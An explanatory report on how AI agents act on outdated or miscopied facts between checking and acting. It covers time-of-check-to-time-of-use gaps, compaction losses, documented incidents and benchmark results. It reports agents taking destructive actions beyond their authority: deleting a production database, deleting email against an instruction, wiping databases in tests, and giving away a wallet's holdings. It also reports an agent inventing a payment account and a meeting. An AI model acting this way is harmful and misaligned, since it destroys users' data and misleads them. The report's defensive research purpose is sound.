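# Keeping verified facts correct between planning and action in AI agent workflows

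## What does it mean to freeze a fact, and why would an agent need to?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools, which let it search a catalogue, query a database, edit a file, send an email or make a payment. Ordinary software around the model, called the runtime, carries out the tool calls, stores state and enforces rules. Some tasks last hours or days, with pauses while a person approves something or another system responds, so an agent may check a fact in the morning and act on it in the afternoon. By then the fact may be wrong, because either its source or the agent's own record of it has changed.

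Engineers can freeze the fact, so that the agent acts on the same value it checked, or have the agent check again just before it acts. Both ideas come from operating systems and databases. Neither is safe in every case, and the choice depends on the kind of fact and on what somebody has already approved.

### How an agent comes to hold an old fact

A language model works only from the text it is given. *When Your Coding Agent Acts on a Fact That Changed* (Rapoport, 2026), a study from the security vendor Backslash, explains that a coding agent's runtime reads a file once and passes the contents to the model, and that nothing updates that text if the file later changes.

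*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model receives a prompt and either answers or requests a tool call. The runtime runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back, until the model stops requesting tools. Codex deliberately keeps the previous prompt unchanged at the start of each new one so that the provider can reuse computation it has already done. Editing an early line would prevent that reuse, so when the working directory changes halfway through a session, Codex adds a new message about it and leaves the old one in place. This works for settings the runtime controls, but nobody adds a message when a supplier edits a web page.

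It is best to treat a tool's result as a reading, which is a value together with its source and the time the agent read it. An agent can easily keep the value but lose the source and time. When a session nears the maximum prompt length, the runtime compacts the conversation. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers building agents on its Claude models, a summary then replaces the older messages, and specific instructions from early on may be lost. Readings can also go out of date while a session is paused. Resuming the session restores its earlier context, including the files the agent had read, so an agent that waited overnight for an approval resumes with yesterday's readings.

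### One purchase and a two-hour wait

In a hypothetical case, a factory's purchasing agent has to buy a pressure valve. At 09:00 it reads on the supplier's product page that the valve costs €480 excluding tax and is certified to the standard the factory needs, and it reads the supplier's bank account number in the factory's accounts system. It checks the account number against the signed contract and the certificate against the certifier's public register. The price needs no separate check because the supplier's page is the authoritative source for it. All three are now verified facts, meaning readings that the agent has checked against an authoritative source at a stated time. The agent drafts the order and sends it to a manager, who approves it at 11:00. The payment goes out at 11:05, which is the commit point, the moment when an action takes lasting effect.

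Any of the following could happen during the wait.

| Fact | Reading at 09:00 | Change before 11:05 | Result if the agent relies on 09:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | €480 excluding tax | At 10:10 the supplier raises it to €510 | The supplier rejects the order or bills the difference |
| Account | Number ending 4417 | At 10:30 the supplier switches banks and closes the account; its new number ends in 9052 | The payment bounces or goes astray |
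| Certificate | Valid in the register | At 10:45 the certifier suspends it | The factory buys a valve it may not install |

Researchers give similar examples. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser agent that decides to buy at a displayed price. The price refreshes while the model is still working, but the confirmation button looks exactly the same. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that looks up a phone number, pays the friend it belongs to and stores the payment address. The number is later reassigned to someone else in the contacts database. On the next request, the agent skips the lookup, uses the stored address and pays a stranger.

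Suppose none of the changes in the table happens, and the product page, the accounts system and the register all stay the same. At 09:50 the runtime still introduces an error when it compacts a long conversation and shortens "€480 excluding tax" to "€480". The manager sees and approves €480, but with tax at 20 per cent the invoice comes to €576.

### Stale, altered, or never true

The price rise, the new bank and the suspended certificate all produce stale facts, meaning that the source changed after the agent read it. The lost words about tax produce an altered copy, meaning that the fact changed in the agent's own text or memory while its source stayed the same. Summarizing is only one way this happens. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports silent errors in documents that models edited over long sessions. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *Stale Does Not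 Mean Unsafe* that some small models miscopied a record's version number.

Third, the fact may never have been true. The supplier may have mistyped €840 as €480 a week ago. The agent may have read the price of a smaller valve from the next row, or the model may have produced a certificate number that no tool returned. Ren and Zhang distinguish staleness from this kind of hallucination, since the stored note in their payment example accurately records what the agent observed.

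To tell these errors apart, someone has to compare the current source, the original reading, and the agent's current wording. If the source differs from the reading, the fact is stale. If the wording differs from the reading, the agent's copy has changed. If all three agree and the fact is still wrong, it was already wrong at 09:00. This comparison works only if the original reading still exists outside the agent's summary, and in many workflows it may not.

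A fix for one kind of error may leave another in place. A protected record of the 09:00 reading preserves the words "excluding tax", but it also preserves the €480 price after the supplier has raised it to €510. Rereading the page catches the increase and restores the missing words, but it also repeats the supplier's typing error, which only a second, independent source can help catch.

Most of the damage from staleness and alteration comes from silent drift, a mismatch that nothing in the workflow reports. Some runtimes report a few cases. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refuses to overwrite a file that has changed since the agent read it. But as Rapoport points out, that guard never applies when the agent reads a value in one file and writes it into another. The purchasing agent similarly carries a value when it copies a number from a web page into a payment form.

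### The gap between checking and using

Security engineers call the underlying flaw time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU. *CWE-367*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as a program checking the state of a resource before using it, when that state can change in between in a way that invalidates the check.

In the textbook case, a privileged program checks that a user may write to a file called /tmp/X, and then opens /tmp/X. Between the two steps, an attacker deletes the file and makes the same name point to the system's password file, so the program opens that instead. Bishop and Dilger, in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (1996), distinguish changes to an object from changes to the binding between a name and the object it refers to. In the purchase, the price rise changes the object, while the bank switch changes a binding, since "the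 supplier's account" now refers to a different account.

Bishop and Dilger also note that a program can avoid this problem by holding a direct handle to the file rather than its name, because later renaming cannot redirect a handle. An account number works in much the same way. If the agent stores 4417, nobody can divert the payment by editing the supplier's record, as they could if the agent stored only "pay the supplier" and looked up the number at 11:05. However, the agent will still have 4417 stored after the supplier has closed the account.

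In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) applied the concept to language-model agents in what they describe as the first study of it. They place the gap between successive tool calls, while the model reads the previous result and works out the next step. They checked 66 multi-step banking, messaging, travel and office tasks by hand and found a possible gap of this kind in 56. Their definition covers changes made by an attacker or by any ordinary outside process. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026), a study of automated approvals in control systems, leaves out attackers. An approval can be right when someone gives it and wrong when the system uses it because conditions have changed in between.

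They also measure an approval's age from the time of the observation behind it, not the time of the verdict. The 11:05 payment comes five minutes after the verdict, but the information it relies on is two hours and five minutes old.

A change inside the gap does not always do harm. Jiang and colleagues count a vulnerability only if a change to the page causes the planned action to land on a different element or value than the agent intended. If the supplier corrects a spelling mistake on the product page at 10:20, the change is benign because the purchase is as justified as before.

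### What "freezing" can refer to

People use the word for three different things, and they protect against different errors.

Fixing the agent's copy of a fact means storing it where the model cannot reword it. The runtime keeps "€480 excluding tax, product page, 09:00" in a separate record and takes the price from there, whatever a later summary contains. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system for checking tool calls against formal rules, does something similar for past actions by preventing later tool output from replacing the facts it recorded for an action. A fixed copy can still go out of date if the price on the product page changes.

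Holding the source still means preventing the fact from changing. The supplier might issue a quotation that binds it to €480 until noon. Software usually uses a lock, and MITRE advises taking the lock before the check so that the program uses the same resource it checked. Preventing change is the strongest form of freezing, but it is the least often available because it needs the cooperation of whoever owns the source. Jiang and colleagues observe that browsers have no standard way for an outside program to pause a web page while the program decides what to do. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, judge that keeping a single database transaction open is neither practical nor sufficient for an agent that reasons across several systems and long pauses. Some facts also should not be held still. For example, a certifier that finds a dangerous valve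 should suspend the certificate at once, even if orders are pending.

Fixing the approved action means tying the manager's consent to particular content: this valve, €480 plus tax, account ending 4417. The runtime then blocks anything else under that approval. LEANGUARD binds consent to the concrete action, its arguments, the resource, the revision of the state and the details on the user's screen. This precision is necessary because an approved instruction can stay the same, word for word, while its effect changes. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* names this failure stale consent. For example, the payee in "Pay the supplier's invoice" depends on what the accounts system holds at 11:05.

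Checking again means rereading the source near the commit point and comparing the result with the earlier reading. Unlike the methods above, it holds nothing fixed. The source can change again right after the new reading, and MITRE warns that shortening the gap between check and use makes an attack harder but doesn't fix the problem. A conditional write closes that gap for the facts it covers, because the target system makes the change only if a stated condition still holds at that moment. For example, the supplier's shop could accept an order marked "only if the price is still €480". Many sources don't offer conditional writes or anything similar.

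### Why neither answer works alone

A frozen value stays the same from planning to payment, but it can become false in the meantime. Refreshing the value makes it true, or at least newer, but it may then differ from what the manager approved. If the price rises from €480 to €510 after approval, an agent that keeps the old price sends the wrong amount, while one that silently updates it spends €30 that nobody authorized. Sending the order back to the manager works when the price changes once a week. When it changes every few minutes, each new approval may arrive after the price has changed again.

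Refreshing a value also doesn't update a decision already based on it. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes a planning agent that stores a plan to ship an order, which the customer then cancels. A second agent retrieves the latest plan and the latest requirement but ships the order anyway, because the plan was based on the earlier requirement and no one had replaced it. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of agent memory, records a related failure within a single system, which retrieved the new evidence but still answered based on the old assumption. In the purchase, the agent could hold both "certificate suspended" and "manager approved, pay at 11:05", and still pay.

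According to UT Austin teaching slides on authorizing agents, if a condition that the human reviewed no longer holds at execution, the agent should stop, prepare a new request, and "never silently stretch the old approval". This is a sound default, but how to apply it depends largely on which conditions the human based the decision on.

### Prices, recipients and claims

A premise is a condition that must still hold for a planned action to be justified. Its form depends on the kind of fact.

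A premise about a price can include a tolerance. Lyu and colleagues give the example of an £80 refund by an agent whose limit is £100. The refund may still go ahead if the company cuts the limit to £90, but not if it cuts it to £50. Similarly, the manager could approve the valve at "up to €500 excluding tax", which would allow a rise to €495 but not to €510. Somebody has to set that margin in advance, since an approval of €480 does not include one. The margin is also useless if the words "excluding tax" are missing, because the tax here is €96, nearly five times the €20 margin.

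The UT Austin slides require the recipients at execution to match the reviewed list exactly, because an account number that is even one digit off is a different account. If the numbers don't match, either one could be right. The supplier may have changed banks, which would make the 09:00 copy out of date. Or a fraudster may have edited the supplier's record, in which case a refresh would replace the correct number with the fraudulent one. The sensible response is to hold the payment and confirm the new number through a separate channel, such as a phone call to a contact the company already had.

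The certificate is harder to check because the evidence for it is usually stored somewhere other than the page that mentions it. At 11:04 the product page still describes the valve as certified. Rereading the page wouldn't show whether that is still true, so the agent has to go back to the register. Even there, a change to the entry doesn't by itself show whether the certificate is still in force. Zheng and colleagues describe a data snapshot that an agent has seen marked as validated and ready for promotion to live use. An audit note or a failed validation would each advance the snapshot's version from 17 to 18, but only the failed validation would make promotion unsafe. The version token, a number or tag that changes whenever a stored item changes, is the same in both cases, so the agent has to look at the validation result itself. Similarly, it has to check whether the valve's certificate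 is still in force, rather than when the certifier last edited the entry.

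## What errors have been documented, and how often do tests reproduce them?

Agents in real use have acted on stale facts, altered copies of facts, and facts that were never true. Public accounts are few, and most come from the person whose agent went wrong, so the stated cause is usually that person's reconstruction. Experiments can show how often such errors occur, but mostly for changes that researchers chose and timed.

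### Incidents with a first-hand account

In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who maintains an online course platform, lost a production database because of a stale fact. He was using Claude Code to set up a second website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and lists what it manages in a state file. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), he recounts that he had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform found no record of existing infrastructure and began building everything again. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the whole production platform. The agent then ran Terraform's destroy command, reasoning that Terraform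 should remove what Terraform had created.

That reasoning was sound until the agent swapped the state file. The same command then deleted the production database, which held two and a half years of student submissions, along with its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it a day later. As with the supplier's bank account in the valve purchase, what a name referred to had changed, and "everything Terraform manages" now included the production system. Nothing flagged the change. Grigorev was watching and let the command run because he too thought it covered only the duplicates. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake created the duplicates, and the swapped file then caused their cleanup to delete the database.

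According to Amazon, an outage on its retail site in early 2026 involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This case differs from those in which a fact changes between planning and action, because the wiki was already wrong when the tool read it. Rereading it just before acting would have returned the same text, and only a check against the systems that the wiki described could have exposed the error. A person also carried out the action, and Amazon blames its own systems for letting one user's error spread so far. AI's role in the wider run of outages is disputed. In March, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that an internal document had first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the reference had disappeared before the meeting that was to discuss them. Amazon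 says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools.

Summer Yue's case appears to be an altered copy, because the agent's record of her wishes changed although neither her wishes nor her inbox had. Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and calendars. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* (2026) quotes her posts. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost the instruction at that point. It began deleting email, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

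Yue was less certain than many retellings suggest. She had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, but wrote that she might have missed one. The extent of the loss is also unclear. Windows Central puts it at hundreds of emails, while Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying the agent deleted the entire inbox.

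The same month, an agent named Lobstar Wilde gave away cryptocurrency worth about $450,000, according to *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* by its developer, pashpashpash. The developer had given the agent a wallet and a social media account. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and sent it 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. Then an overly long tool name made the session impossible to load, and the developer had to start a new one without the old conversation. The agent reread its logs and recovered its habits, including buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token for people who begged for money, but not the fact that it already held 52 million tokens. It bought about $300 worth, checked the balance, mistook the whole amount for the new purchase and sent it all.

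This is closest to an altered copy, since the agent's record had lost a fact that was still true of the wallet. But the balance it read was correct and seconds old, so reading it again would not have helped. To work out how much it had just bought, the agent needed to subtract the balance from before the purchase. The figures deserve some caution because, by the developer's account, attention to the mistake drove trading that paid fees into the agent's wallet, which ended up holding over $300,000, six times the original sum.

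Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent that used information that was never true. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small office shop for about a month, and for a time it told customers to pay into a made-up account on the payment app Venmo. Its internal notes also came to describe a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. Keeping a protected copy of those notes would only have preserved the false record.

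The latest case, from November 2026, has no settled cause. An investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs after his agent put four cartons of 18 into a grocery cart. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent at first found no note explaining why it had chosen four cartons, then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of Smith's shopping list. Smith replied that the list had no such line. He calls this a hallucination, which may be right, but a misread photo or an item left over from an earlier list could have led to the same order. An explanation that a model writes afterwards is new text, which can't be checked without a log of what the agent read. The agent's message mentions "the cart you checked out", so Smith apparently completed the order himself without noticing the eggs.

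### How thin the record is

Independent confirmation is rare even for the best-known cases. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) covers Yue's emails, but the entry dates from June, almost four months after the event, and relies on her own report. Press coverage mostly repeats the same posts.

Cobo's *Silent Override* (2026), a post from a company that sells cryptocurrency custody services, describes an error that would be important if confirmed. A user had told a trading agent to fix the margin for a trade at 0.1 SOL (one SOL, a cryptocurrency unit, was then worth about $83). The exchange required 20 cents more, so the agent doubled the margin to 0.2 SOL and reported success. Cobo names neither the user nor the agent, and no independent account has surfaced. The same post attributes a second case to "a user", but Cobo's companion post, *The $2 Lost in "Shadow Custody"* (2026),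 reports that the firm discovered that behaviour in its own product testing. The margin story may well be true, but it cannot count as a documented incident.

Research on the problem is also sparse. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers on the software layer in which agents carry out their actions and found two on gaps between checking a fact and using it. The survey cites a review of 290 public misuse reports across 13 agent frameworks, but that review concerns how agents get access to files. Rashidi discarded a detailed breakdown of those reports from a search summary because the review's abstract gave only the total.

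Incidents become public when somebody notices an obvious result, such as a missing database or an unexpected six dozen eggs. An invoice paid at last week's price is much harder to notice, so the few known cases are almost no help in estimating how common these errors are.

### When a file changes after the agent reads it

Rapoport's experiment at Backslash Security, published in August 2026, measured how often a coding agent acts on a value that has changed since the agent read it. The agent was Claude Code, running either Anthropic's Sonnet 5 or its more capable Opus 5. In each run, the agent first read a configuration file, and Rapoport recorded what it saw. The file then changed through an ordinary event, such as a saved edit, a download of colleagues' work or a switch to another branch of the code, and the agent was not told. Later in the same session, Rapoport asked it to do a routine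 job that depended on the value. Claude Code ran in its automatic mode, in which a classifier, not a person, decides which actions may go ahead.

There were four setups, with twelve runs per model in each.

| Setup | Change after the reading | Error counted | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login requirement | Off becomes on | Writes production settings with login checks off | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
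| Secret access key | Replaced after a leak | Writes the old key into a deployment script | 0 of 12 (wrote no key) | 12 of 12 |
| Database address | Moved to a new server | Writes the old address into the connection code | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Database cleanup | Target switches from test to production | Wipes the production database | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 (data recovered) |

Rapoport scored the files the agent left behind and ignored the agent's own account of its work. The "databases" were small text files, which made a wipe easy to verify and kept real data out of danger. Every run had a matched control, identical except that nothing changed between the steps, and no control wrote a wrong value. The unannounced change is therefore the likely cause of the errors, rather than a general inability to do the job. The controls were uninformative in a separate batch that asked for the wipe directly,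 because a permission rule blocked the script in both control runs. In the batches behind the table, clearing the data was one of four requested tasks, and the control runs left production untouched.

The two models failed in different places. Opus wrote the new database address in 11 of 12 runs but the retired key in all 12. Sonnet never wrote a key. In eight runs it produced a script that reads the key from its file each time the script runs, and in the other four it proposed that approach and asked first. Rapoport points out that a value read only when it is needed cannot go stale beforehand. According to the comment in the script, though, Sonnet did this to keep secrets out of the code, so good security practice protected it from a change it had not detected.

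In seven of twelve cleanup runs, Opus avoided wiping production by rereading the configuration just before running the script. It found "prod" where it expected "dev" and stopped. In the other five, it wiped production, reread the file afterwards and restored the data from version control, software that keeps earlier copies of files. It could do this only because the database was a text file under version control, unlike a real production database. Sonnet destroyed the data in ten runs and then reported what it had done. Both models could see evidence of the switch, because the chore's first item was to note the current branch.

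Rapoport advises reading the rates as ranges because they vary between batches, but the examples given vary little. Sonnet used the old database address in 5 of 6 runs in one batch and 11 of 12 in another, and Opus wrote the old login setting in 5 of 6 and 10 of 12. The small number of runs is a larger source of uncertainty. A result of 10 in 12 is consistent with a true rate from about 55 to 95 per cent. Even the difference between Sonnet's ten wipes and Opus's five could be due to chance, since two equally error-prone models would differ by that much about 9 per cent of the time. The difference on the database address, 11 against 1, is far too large to be due to chance.

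Backslash designed the scenarios and has a commercial interest in finding failures, because it sells software for controlling AI agents on employees' computers. The controls and the scoring from files make the result more credible than a typical vendor demonstration, but they do not show that the four scenarios are representative of programmers' work.

### Why the modified-file check stayed silent

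Claude Code's check against overwriting a changed file worked as designed throughout. In the login setup, the agent read `config.py` and wrote `prod_settings.py`. The check didn't catch the change to `config.py` because the agent wasn't writing to that file. Nothing linked the word "False" in `prod_settings.py` to the line it came from.

To catch this, a check would have to follow values as well as files. The runtime would need to record that the login setting came from `config.py` and check it against that file again when the agent wrote it elsewhere. This is harder than comparing two versions of one file, because the value passes through the model, which may rename it, combine it with others or reword it.

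The check missed the database wipe for another reason. The agent edited no file. It ran a script that read the current configuration correctly, but the agent's reason for running it was stale. Rapoport adds that an ordinary approval step would not have helped, because a reviewer would have seen only `./reset_db.sh`, which looks the same whichever database it would clear.

The two setups therefore call for opposite remedies. The login setting needed a fresh reading, because the newest value was the right one. For the cleanup, Rapoport had named the test environment in the request, but the script's fresh reading of the configuration sent the command to production. If the agent had passed "dev" to the script as a fixed target, the script would have cleared the correct database.

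### How many tasks contain a gap

Lilienthal and Hong found that 56 of the 66 tasks in their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, leave time for a fact to change after the agent reads it and before the agent acts on it. They started with 97 tasks from an existing test suite and removed those that test a different kind of attack or need only a single tool call. They then judged by hand whether a later call relied on something an earlier call had read. These labels don't measure whether an agent would notice a change.

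The researchers also tried three defences in 2025, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the gains were small. Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later reduced the number of flawed plans from 55 to 53. A monitor for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25 per cent of the flawed sequences in the reference solutions and only 14 per cent in the agent's own plans. The researchers blame the poor result on the monitor having access to the tool descriptions but not the user's request. The third defence joined each risky pair into one operation, so the model no longer had to process the first result before the second call began. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

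With all three in place, the share of executed task runs that contained a flaw fell from 12 per cent to 8 per cent. Those percentages are hard to reconcile with 55 flawed plans in 66 tasks, which is 83 per cent. The most likely explanation is that they include only the runs that the monitor flagged. A monitor that catches 14 per cent of 55 flawed plans catches about eight, and eight in 66 is 12 per cent. If so, the improvement is about three tasks, and most of the gaps went uncounted both before and after. The reduction in the gap's length is a firmer result, although a shorter gap only makes an unlucky change less likely.

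### When the source changes during the task

The web pages that browser agents use can change on their own, often within seconds. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases, nine on pages they built and five on real websites. The pages they built changed on a fixed schedule, timed so that each change came after the agent looked at the page and before it next acted. All ten agents failed every case in which a time limit ran out or a value such as a price or stock level changed. Seven also failed every case in which the layout moved. The other three passed those cases because they select a button by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen. In total, the agents failed 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and case.

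The study shows that each failure can happen when the timing is bad, but its results are not error rates per click. In a later round, the researchers counted a case as failed if any of ten runs went wrong. Bad timing can also occur without an attacker. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement sometimes loads late over the spot that an agent is about to click.

Jiang and colleagues then modified one of the agents to compare the page with its earlier state just before each action, and it no longer failed in any of the 14 cases. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the action, compared with the roughly ten seconds the model might spend planning. The check also stops the agent for harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement. A simpler remedy, a standing instruction to be careful about page updates, made no measurable difference.

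*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test from Meta, has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with twelve apps, and the clock keeps running while the model works. In one scenario, the agent arranges to view a property with a friend and must update the calendar if the friend replies with a different time. In another, it must order a cab if nobody has answered within three minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had the best overall score, 42 per cent, but did badly on the scenarios with deadlines.

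That figure covers much more than handling change, including plain searches and ambiguous requests, and the models date from 2025, yet people sometimes cite it as evidence that agents can't cope with change. Gaia2's runtime also inserts any waiting notifications of important events into the prompt before each model call. The test therefore measures whether an agent responds properly to changes it is told about, and doesn't cover silent drift.

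In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) came closer to reproducing silent drift by building simulated office software in which a record changes only after the agent has seen the old value. Before running any model, they checked that the change took effect as intended, that the task was still solvable and that the automatic grader could distinguish correct results from incorrect ones. Without such checks, a bug in the test can look like a mistake by the agent.

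In the researchers' first task, the agent had to book a suitable clinic appointment using email, a calendar and a booking site. After the agent had seen a session's location, the site moved the session without announcing the change. The researchers varied what the agent saw when confirming the booking. With nothing extra on the screen, Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 attempts. With a reminder to verify the details and a link to the original record, it succeeded in 2. With the new location on the screen, it succeeded in 15. The improvement over the reminder remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. An attempt also failed if the agent ran out of permitted steps, so some of the 16 failures with nothing extra on the screen may not have been bookings at the wrong location.

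The second task was to approve an insurance claim. The correct amount was the claim minus the deductible, or the policy's current limit if that was lower. For example, if a customer claims €900 with a €100 deductible, and the limit drops from €1,000 to €600 after the agent has read the policy, the agent should approve €600. An agent relying on the earlier reading would approve €800. Opus 5 looked up the policy again without prompting and was right in 10 of 10 attempts. Sonnet 5 was right in 1 of 10 attempts, but in 9 of 10 when the approval screen showed the current policy. This improvement was statistically significant in the preregistered test, but not after the stricter correction for all the study's comparisons.

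Opus 5 had no successes on one task and a perfect score on the other, much as it had caught the new database address but missed the new key in Rapoport's experiment. Two companies using different software and tasks both found that a model's success at catching one change did not reliably predict whether it would catch the next. Kadu and colleagues warn against ranking the models on their results, because the conditions differed. They also tested their grading pipeline on deliberately corrupted records. It accepted none of the 26 records in one set as clean, but caught only 25 of 39 in a second set, which came from outside. Any large run could therefore contain a few wrong verdicts, though hardly enough to explain a jump from 2 successes to 15.

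Rapoport's advice in the Backslash post includes telling the agent to reread a source before copying its value into another file, but the post reports no runs that test this. In the clinic task, a reminder with a direct link to the record rescued only 2 of 16 attempts, and in the browser tests a general warning rescued none. A specific order to reread a named file might do better than either, but so far there is much stronger support for showing the agent the current value.

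### From test rates to ordinary use

The rate that matters to someone who runs an agent is the product of three probabilities:

errors per task = P(the source changes in the gap) × P(the agent uses the old value, given a change) × P(the difference matters)

Rapoport, Kadu and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues mostly estimate the middle term. They made the change happen in every test run, which sets the first term to one, and they chose changes that made the old value wrong, which sets the third term to one. A result of 10 in 12 therefore does not mean that an agent writes unsafe settings in 83 per cent of its sessions.

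The first term depends heavily on how long the agent waits. If a price changes once a week on average, at random times, the chance that it changes during a two-hour wait for approval is about 1.2 per cent. During the 1.7 seconds between tool calls in TOCTOU-Bench, the chance is about three in a million. If the agent misses 10 changes in 12, the two-hour wait produces a wrong price in about one order in a hundred, while the 1.7-second gap almost never produces one. Gaps of a few seconds matter in practice when the source changes constantly, as a web page or stock quote does, or when an attacker times the change.

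Broader benchmarks don't supply this term either, because their designers decide how often things change. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) introduces ReScopeBench, a set of 352 tasks with 26 changes to rules, permissions, resources and tools between tasks, or about one change for every 14 tasks.

Rapoport calls the Backslash rates a floor because the old value was still fresh in the agent's prompt and because the experiment did not measure other ways that agents can lose touch with their surroundings. This is plausible for the middle term, since longer sessions also bring compaction. The rates are not a floor for errors in daily use, where most values do not change between reading and acting and many changes are benign. Human supervision also lowers the error rate by an unknown amount, though it misses some errors. Grigorev watched the agent choose the command that deleted his database,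 and Smith checked out a cart containing 72 eggs.

A company could estimate the missing terms from its own records. It would have to store each reading with its source and time, compare it with what the source held at the commit point, and count every mismatch, including those that caused no harm. This requires a history of the source as well as the agent's log. If the source is a supplier's web page, the company may have to take its own snapshots.

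## How do verified facts change inside an agent's own notes?

A verified fact can change when it is copied, as the valve price did when it lost the words "excluding tax". This can happen in four main situations: the runtime summarizes a long conversation, the model retypes a value instead of copying it, one agent hands its work to another, or a paused workflow resumes by rerunning a step. Each time, a language model writes new text where ordinary software could have copied the old text unchanged.

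### Summarizing a long conversation

Models are good at finding facts that are still in the prompt. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 7,000 facts about drugs, which almost filled its prompt, and it answered every question about them exactly. They then had it compress 2,000 such facts into about 3,000 characters. Working from this summary, it answered 40 per cent of the questions correctly and said it didn't have the information for the rest.

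The summary had room for only one and a half characters per fact, so heavy losses were unavoidable. But the model could at least detect that those facts were missing. An agent can look up a price again if it is missing from its notes, but if the notes say "€480", nothing shows that two words have been dropped.

Instructions can also disappear unnoticed, because the agent can carry on without them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into long conversations, then had several models and other compression tools shorten the conversations. The shortened versions kept 17 per cent of the instructions on average, though GPT-5.4-mini kept anywhere from 7 to 98 per cent depending on the setting.

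The same researchers staged a version of the OpenClaw email incident with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They told the agent to suggest deletions and wait for permission. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the runtime compacted the conversation into a summary, but afterwards it deleted email without permission in 30. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted email in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. When the instruction was repeated after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions out of 100, so a rule this important needs software that blocks unauthorized deletions.

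Stronger models lose instructions too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on programming tasks long enough to need many summaries. The task prompt contained three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. Although each summary request asked the model to keep constraints, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth lacked about two. Each summary drew on the one before it, so a lost rule never came back. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 of the three rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7.

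Salle and colleagues found a milder loss in 44 real coding sessions, where 81 per cent of users' requirements survived the next summary. Limits on what to touch disappeared 37 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for descriptions of what to build. The researchers' explanation is that a coding agent can recover much of its task from the files it has written, while an instruction about how to work often exists only in the conversation.

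### Retyping a value, or a whole document

A language model copies an account number into a payment form by generating it piece by piece, so it can leave out a zero or swap two digits. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, suggest that a model copies by looking for an earlier place where the same few characters occur and continuing from there. This works well when every stretch of the text is distinctive, but when the text repeats itself, several places match equally well and the model can lose its position.

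Their tests fit this explanation. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often failed to reproduce strings of zeros and ones or lists of measurements from regular waves, and their accuracy on the longer inputs was often well below 50 per cent. The researchers deliberately chose repetitive inputs. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models copy random text almost flawlessly but overrun or stop early on long runs of one letter. A single account number is far shorter than most of these test strings, so the risk of an error in each number is probably small. Many account numbers also include check digits, which let a bank reject most copying errors. Prices have no check digits, so a plausible error, such as €840 for €480, is harder to catch.

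Small risks of error add up when an agent copies many values, as in a batch of invoices. If a model copies each number correctly 999 times in 1,000, and its slips are independent, it has about a 90 per cent chance of copying 100 numbers without error and about a 61 per cent chance with 500. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, measured a much steeper decline in eleven open models that had to copy long decimals into a program. With 100 numbers, about 41 per cent of runs were perfect. With 300 or 500, none of 4,400 runs were. Some outputs may have hit a length limit, and stronger models exist, so these rates are a poor guide to current products. Regardless of the exact rates, the researchers recommend that the model plan the work and that ordinary software write and check the exact values.

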